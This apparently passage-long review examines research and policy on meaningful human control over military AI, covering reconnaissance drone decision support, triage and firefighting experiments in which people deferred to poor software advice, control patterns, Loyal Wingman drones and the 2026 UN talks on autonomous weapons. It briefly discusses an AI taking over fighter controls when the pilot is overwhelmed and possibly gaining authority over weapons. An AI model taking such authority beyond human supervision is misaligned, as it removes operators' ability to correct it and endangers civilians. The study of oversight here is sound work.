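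Eight people may well be enough to find requirements like these, but the study cannot show that a design gives soldiers control. It did not compare designs, and the soldiers were reacting to a robot that did not exist, so nobody could check whether they would have caught its mistakes.

### What the triage experiments found

TNO researchers had already compared designs in a medical setting. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked seven health professionals to do triage in a simulated pandemic. They had to send each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, with too few beds for everyone. After a round alone, they tried three designs:

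1. The software gave advice and the professional decided.
2. The software divided the patients between itself and the professional, who could overrule the division.
3. The software decided about every patient, using values that the professional had stated beforehand in a questionnaire.

Five of the seven ranked the advice design first, mainly because they felt in complete control. Six liked the third design least. None of them felt that stating their values in advance gave them control, even when they thought the software was following those values.

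The professionals' feeling of control was a poor guide to how much control they had, though. Many changed their minds when the advice differed from their own view. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from ten people without medical expertise, who had chosen care for the same patients with no limit on beds. Explanations did little to stop the professionals from deferring to the advice, because they rarely read them under time pressure. The result raises a concern about the 2022 paper's DSS, which also gives advice and leaves the decision to a person.

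Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) ran a follow-up in February 2021 with 21 participants who had no medical background. They measured how often decisions followed the ethical guidelines for triage, as judged by an experienced ambulance nurse. Sharing the patients with the software gave the best results, followed by taking its advice. Software that worked alone from prior instructions did not do significantly better than participants who worked alone. Participants' ratings of their own control again failed to match the results, as they did not differ significantly between the designs.

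The experiment gives good reason to doubt control through a list of abstract values, but much less reason to doubt a concrete rule such as keeping away from a village. The researchers' conclusion that prior control seems to add little to MHC therefore goes too far for the drone. Participants gave their instructions by answering a few questions about whether age, gender, family or profession should count, and could not preview and correct what the software would do with the answers. The software also filled intensive care beds by a fixed rule, whereas participants could save a bed for someone sicker. What participants said they valued did not predict their decisions, which the researchers blame mostly on the questionnaire.

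*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) reports a larger experiment with more encouraging results for the DSS. In it, 72 participants supervised software in simulated firefighting. The software kept the less morally sensitive decisions and passed the others to the participant, who could also take back decisions from the software. Measured control was higher when the software was less autonomous. Participants also took back more decisions when the software explained the possible consequences, especially in the more sensitive situations. This supports a screen that shows likely effects on civilians and troops. However, the participants came from a university and the researchers' contacts, and taking back a decision does not guarantee that the person will make it well.

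### Five patterns of control

The 2024 patterns paper, by van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, asks what people need to have in their heads for control to be meaningful. Steen was not an author. The answer depends on the pattern:

| Pattern | What people do | What they need | Example |
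|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time | One person directs the machine as it acts | Situation awareness | Small reconnaissance drone |
| 2. Distributed real-time | Several people do so together | Situation awareness spread across the group | Crew of a Reaper drone |
| 3. Prior | People give precise instructions in advance | Anticipatory awareness: foreseeing the moral risks | Harpy, a munition that searches for a radar for up to two hours |
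| 4. Goal-based | People set a goal and the machine chooses the actions | Anticipatory awareness, and understanding how the system pursues goals | Fictional microdrones that hunt people by their faces |
| 5. Human-machine teaming | People and machines work together and coordinate when necessary | Justified trust in the team | Soldiers and robot dogs searching a house |

Van Diggelen and colleagues use the microdrones from *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film that warns about autonomous weapons, as an example of inadequate human control. An operator who uploads a target's photograph could hardly foresee how the drones would treat bystanders or a lookalike, so the researchers judge the weapon insufficiently controllable and unethical.

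Their example of prior control is closer to Steen's drone. Someone at a base sends a drone low over a village on a route that avoids sacred buildings. That person has control if the village is as they imagined it, but may lose control if the drone meets a funeral procession that nobody foresaw, even though it follows its instructions perfectly. The naval mine has the same problem. Harpy's time limit partly addresses this, since the operator has to foresee only the next two hours.

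The patterns also help with an issue the 2022 paper leaves unresolved, where one soldier, the operator, looks at the screen and another, the team leader, decides. Under the second pattern, neither soldier needs to understand the whole situation, but together they must, so the screen has to help the operator tell the team leader what matters. The drone's no-fly areas add some of the third pattern.

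The patterns are numbered by complexity, not quality. Higher-numbered patterns need more sophisticated machines and make it harder to say who is responsible, so van Diggelen and colleagues want a compelling reason for using them, such as jammed radio links or more robots than people can steer.

### Was teaming feasible?

The 2024 patterns paper says that MHC based on human-machine teaming is "not yet feasible", whereas the 2022 paper argues that HMT can promote MHC. This apparent contradiction comes mostly from two different senses of teaming. The loose sense covers the drone and its DSS, which the patterns paper would class as real-time control, a form it considers well understood. The fifth pattern in that paper uses the strict sense, in which the machine must understand what its teammates know, communicate at the right moments and adjust its work to theirs, and people must have good grounds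 for trusting it to do so. The 2022 claim can therefore stand for the drone and its DSS, but it does not support the idea of a drone as a real teammate.

Van Diggelen and colleagues based their verdict partly on the large language models of the time, which they thought too limited for human-level teaming. AI agents have since become far more capable, so that reason is now much weaker, but people's trust in them still needs to be justified. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), a robot used a language model to help divide a tangram puzzle between itself and a person. All but one participant preferred a version that took voice commands to one in which the robot set the pace. The exception trusted the robot to optimise the work without understanding how it did so, which would be risky in a house search.

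A more capable agent may be harder to predict because it can find more ways to reach a goal. Soldiers would need long trials with the agent before their trust in it was justified, including trials in which an enemy tries to deceive it. Teaming in the strict sense may now be technically feasible, but people would not necessarily have meaningful control over better agents.

### Feedback beyond the two soldiers

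All these designs focus on the people closest to the machine. In *We need better images of AI and better conversations about AI*, Steen, Timan and colleagues (2024) take a wider view. They object to pictures of AI as a shiny humanoid or a floating electronic brain because such pictures hide the people and organisations around it. They turn instead to cybernetics, a field popular in the 1950s and 1960s that studies how people and machines use feedback to stay on course.

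Steen and colleagues give the example of a team of two soldiers and five robots searching buildings that an enemy has recently attacked. They describe two basic loops. In one, each robot uses its sensors to adjust its own movements, for example on a flight of stairs. In the other, the soldiers use a robot's pictures to send it elsewhere. Steen and colleagues then add wider loops. The soldiers report to commanders, who can make more consequential decisions and answer for them. The team stores what it has learned for later missions. Information from the missions can also help developers improve the robots and help shape the law, for instance on liability for harm that robots cause.

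The wider loops are too slow to correct a decision that someone has to make in seconds, but they can improve the next instructions. After the flight over the funeral, the soldiers could tell their commander, the next briefing could include a question about local ceremonies, and the developers could change the drone so that it climbs and alerts the operator when it detects a crowd. Steen and colleagues stress that feedback must reach the right people at the right time, in a form they can use.

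In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report for a Dutch research project on drone swarms, Longo (2026) warns that organisations can turn a principle such as MHC into logs and confirmation prompts, so that operators keep formal responsibility but lose any practical chance to object. Steen and colleagues also leave open whether robots that learn from feedback stay reliable and safe as they change. Soldiers who have spent months learning what a robot does would have to keep learning, because after an update their trust might no longer be justified.

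## Unarmed drones and the debate on autonomous weapons

Steen and his colleagues gave their drone cameras and a radio but no weapon. They had noticed that discussions become polarised as soon as someone mentions autonomous machines that can kill. Some people want to build them for strategic reasons and trust that meaningful human control (MHC) will work. Others reject them because they think MHC is too hard to achieve, and some want a ban on principle. This dispute draws attention away from questions such as how low a drone may fly over a village, or what a soldier should know about a hospital before reporting it. Such questions are easier to discuss when the drone is unarmed, and armies will face them whatever happens to autonomous weapons.

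The 2022 paper leaves out the hardest case, though, because studying an unarmed drone cannot show whether a person would stop a wrongful attack in time. The prospect of autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, led people to demand MHC. Van Diggelen and colleagues recall that in 2015 more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond MHC. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps people caught up in armed conflict, still uses the term in this way. Its November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged states to preserve MHC "over the use of force".

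Steen and his colleagues answer that an unarmed drone can still help to kill people. If the operator labels a farmer "enemy troops, threat", headquarters may order an attack. Voss writes in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that commanders need intelligence to comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war. They need it to determine whether a target is a military objective, whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate, and which precautions to take. Steen's drone could supply information for all three decisions. A mistake in that information can kill civilians even if the person who fires acts correctly on it.

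### A long chain of decisions

The soldier with the tablet is only one of many people who make decisions. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate this with a 24-stage scheme from *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), published by the UN's disarmament research institute. The stages run from the political decision to go to war, through strategy and target selection, to the attack itself. The chain resembles an iceberg because only the last few stages are visible and do physical harm. Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that there is no single moral decision-maker.

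This supports the choice of a reconnaissance drone, but it also raises the "problem of many hands" that Van Diggelen and colleagues mention, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. A government could also defend a weapon that nobody can stop by pointing to earlier human decisions in the chain, such as going to war and approving the mission.

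Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) distinguish the quality of human involvement, which training and design can improve, from the question of which decisions only people may make. They consider the second more important, and focus on the last interaction between a person and a weapon before the weapon delivers force. The 2022 paper, by contrast, is almost entirely about quality. A good decision support system helps a soldier judge well, but it does not determine whether a weapon further along the chain may attack without human approval.

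The two views are compatible. According to Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), most participants in the debate agree that control should mean more than the chance to abort an attack at the last moment. But earlier decisions don't replace that chance.

A long chain also gives less protection than it seems to if people pass on each other's mistakes. Suppose the software mislabels 100 farmers as fighters, and the operator and an analyst at headquarters would each catch 80 of these errors working alone. If their checks are independent, only 4 errors get through. If the analyst sees only the label that the operator approved, and trusts it, 20 get through. The numbers are invented, but sending headquarters the picture and the software's uncertainty along with the label seems a simple way to improve the 2022 design.

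### Judgement under time pressure

All this assumes that the operator is prepared to disagree with the software. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank's policy note on AI decision support in military targeting, gives reasons to doubt this. If software increasingly guides or dictates parts of a commander's proportionality assessment, cognitive biases may weaken the commander's own ability to judge the context. The resulting decisions might be justifiable by an algorithm but still break the law, and at high speed and on a large scale they could lead to more civilian harm. The note makes a legal argument and does not measure how often this happens.

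Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, describes real cases in which operators of the Patriot air defence system failed to override it when it identified friendly aircraft as enemy targets, and the aircraft came under fire. Enemark thinks the cause was probably too much trust in the system. He notes that such trust can come from laziness or complacency, but also from a situation so fast and confusing that people feel they have no choice. Training may help with complacency, but it can't give operators more time, and a screen showing four ethical perspectives could make the overload worse.

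The closest controlled evidence comes from the Dutch simulations of triage and firefighting. In these, even health professionals often deferred to poor advice, but a well-chosen explanation made participants more ready to step in. An army can't use these results to estimate how many mislabelled farmers its soldiers would miss, because none of the participants had to identify people in a drone's pictures, let alone while in danger.

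This evidence is a reason to protect the operator's judgement in any design that relies on it. The DSS could prompt operators to enter their own label before it shows the software's, so that they can compare the two. This takes time, but an unarmed drone can often circle again while the soldiers think. When the troops face an imminent threat, there may not be time for this. The DSS should then at least mark the label as unchecked, so that headquarters does not assume the operator considered it carefully.

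### When the drone is armed

Enemark's article is about "Loyal Wingmen", AI-equipped armed drones that would fly beside a crewed fighter jet. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force Secretary, envisaged up to five of them per jet and compared the pilot to a quarterback who calls the plays. The pilot might tell the drones to fly in a certain direction and look for certain kinds of objects, but would not steer them continuously. One existing model, the Valkyrie, can reportedly carry two small bombs.

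Supervising a drone from nearby has moral advantages over controlling it from another continent. A short radio link is harder to jam than a satellite link, and its signal arrives a few seconds sooner. If a civilian walks into the target area after a launch, those seconds may be enough to divert the missile.

Enemark argues that control is meaningful only if people have time to override the AI before it does unjust harm. A pilot in combat who has to choose from a rapidly generated list of targets might not notice that one of them is a civilian aircraft. The 2022 paper's tablet would not solve this. Enemark cites a warning that it would not be enough to "just strap an iPad onto [their] leg and go from there". Fewer people stand between the machine's classification and the harm than in Steen's scenario, and they have much less time. The pilot would have to learn most of what a DSS could teach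 them about a hospital or a village before taking off.

To deal with overload, designers of the Tempest, a British, Italian and Japanese fighter, are also considering helmet sensors that would monitor the pilot's brain signals. The AI could take over if the pilot became overwhelmed or lost consciousness. This makes sense for keeping the aircraft in the air, but if it applied to weapons too, the AI would gain authority over them just when the pilot was least able to supervise it.

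Some military researchers hope instead to speed up the pilot with a brain-computer interface, a device that passes signals directly between the brain and a machine. Enemark accepts that this might let pilots intervene faster to spare civilians, but opposes it for two reasons. A captured pilot with an implant might still be able to summon a drone strike, so the captors could treat the pilot as a continuing threat and kill the pilot or forcibly remove the implant. Pilots might also come to feel at one with the AI, so that the idea of overriding it no longer made sense to them.

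The danger to prisoners depends on surgical implants, and a removable device would reduce it, although Enemark fears that captors might harm any pilot they suspected of having an implant. The loss of moral agency is a guess, because no pilot uses the technology in this way. Enemark recommends that armed drones remain controllable by people without such devices, and this advice does not depend on either prediction. If a pilot cannot properly supervise five drones, the obvious solution is to fly fewer or to let them attack fewer kinds of target.

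### A ban or limits on context?

Steen's own paper does not address a ban, but in a 2023 chapter that he co-wrote, van Diggelen and colleagues argue against banning all weapons that are not under MHC. An inspector can detect an illegal chemical in a weapon but cannot detect MHC by examining the machine, because MHC is a relation between people, technology and context. They add that a badly defined ban could put irresponsible limits on the armies that accept it, and that it might be immoral to expose soldiers to direct fire because a robot did not meet the requirement for MHC under all possible conditions.

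Van Diggelen and colleagues would rather limit autonomy to specified contexts. Their example is Goalkeeper, a gun made by Thales that protects ships against missiles and can fire by itself. Navies use its autonomous mode only in open waters and against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Similarly, an army might allow armed land robots on open battlefields but not in towns, where civilians are more likely to be present. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that no context would be acceptable for systems that can do great harm and are too unpredictable for people to control, which amounts to a ban on those systems.

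This concession brings them close to the treaty the ICRC wants. In an August 2026 paper, the ICRC (2026) calls for a "two-tier" approach in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest. In a working paper from the same month, the ICRC (2026) proposes limiting the remaining weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Goalkeeper would probably stay legal, since an incoming missile is such a target. The disagreement is therefore mostly about weapons that target people, and about whether limits should bind every state or be left to each army.

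Unlike missiles, people can surrender, so an autonomous weapon that targets them would have to recognise when a fighter gives up. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports concerns about what such a weapon would do when someone surrenders or is wounded. Better software could address the concern about surrender, but not the objection on principle from UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric. In a joint appeal of 2023, which *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes, they called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross".

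Detecting MHC is a less serious problem than van Diggelen and colleagues suggest, because a treaty could regulate target profiles, which are more concrete. A target profile is the set of conditions under which a system applies force, and Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) notes that every system that finds and strikes targets by itself needs one. States could forbid profiles that match people. In its submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC adds that human control can guide how states draft and interpret a treaty even if the text does not list it as a requirement.

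Inspectors would still have trouble checking a profile that an army can change with a software update. But limits on context have the same weakness, since inspecting an armed robot can't show whether its owners will keep it out of towns. The law of war already forbids much conduct that no inspection of equipment could reveal in advance.

Limits that each army sets for itself are also easy to relax. In March 2026 the ICRC (2026) warned of a trend towards loosening the constraints on where, and against what, autonomous weapons may be used. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said in its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology and that delay put civilians at risk.

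Van Diggelen and colleagues are right that a treaty could put its members at a disadvantage against an enemy that ignored it. Members could still send unarmed or remotely controlled robots into direct fire in place of soldiers, but an enemy can jam the radio links. Even so, the two-tier treaty looks like the better option. It would ban unpredictable weapons, which the chapter would exclude anyway, and make the contextual limits that the chapter recommends legally binding. Beyond what the chapter proposes, it would ban targeting people, and the Goalkeeper example is not an argument against that.

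### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade in a Group of Governmental Experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the group affirmed that control over these weapons is necessary to comply with international law. By August 2026 it had a draft report with a set of elements for a possible agreement. The ICRC (2026) thought the draft captured much of the discussion and the areas where states had converged.

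The Convention's review conference in November 2026 did not open treaty negotiations on these elements. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but decisions require consensus. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported on the last scheduled day that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. The next morning, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain open. Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) reported that the 128 countries will keep talking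 until 2028.

A 2023 US Defense Department directive, which Enemark quotes, requires designers to allow the people who command and operate a weapon to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". In the ICRC's 2018 blog post *Autonomous weapons*, Merel Ekelhof compared this wording with MHC and other formulas and found that their detailed descriptions had much in common. But the US wording leaves open what level is appropriate, so a government can read it to require rather little.

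After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). Without a text, it is unclear which decisions the agreement covers or what counts as involvement.

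TNO carried out the robot dog study for the Dutch defence ministry, which has committed itself to ensuring and maintaining MHC. According to the 2023 chapter, the ministry was not planning to arm such robots. Together with the foreign ministry, it had also commissioned the research behind Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), on how autonomous technology affects military decisions.

TNO's work could most easily inform Dutch policy, because the ministry is already a client. It could also make the US rule more precise. The 2023 chapter proposes measuring "moral ability" by checking whether the person who decides had enough expertise, time and situation awareness. An army could set minimum levels for these and test its operators against them. At the UN, the chapter's account of context could help states write the restrictions on weapons that remain legal, but it is less useful for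 deciding whether machines may target people at all. The studies of people who follow poor advice show that "involved" is too weak a word in the understanding between the United States and China, because a person can be involved in a decision and still follow poor advice.

There is no clear evidence that any government or treaty document cites the 2022 paper or the 2023 chapter. Enemark writes about meaningful human control, human-machine teaming and drones, but does not cite either work.
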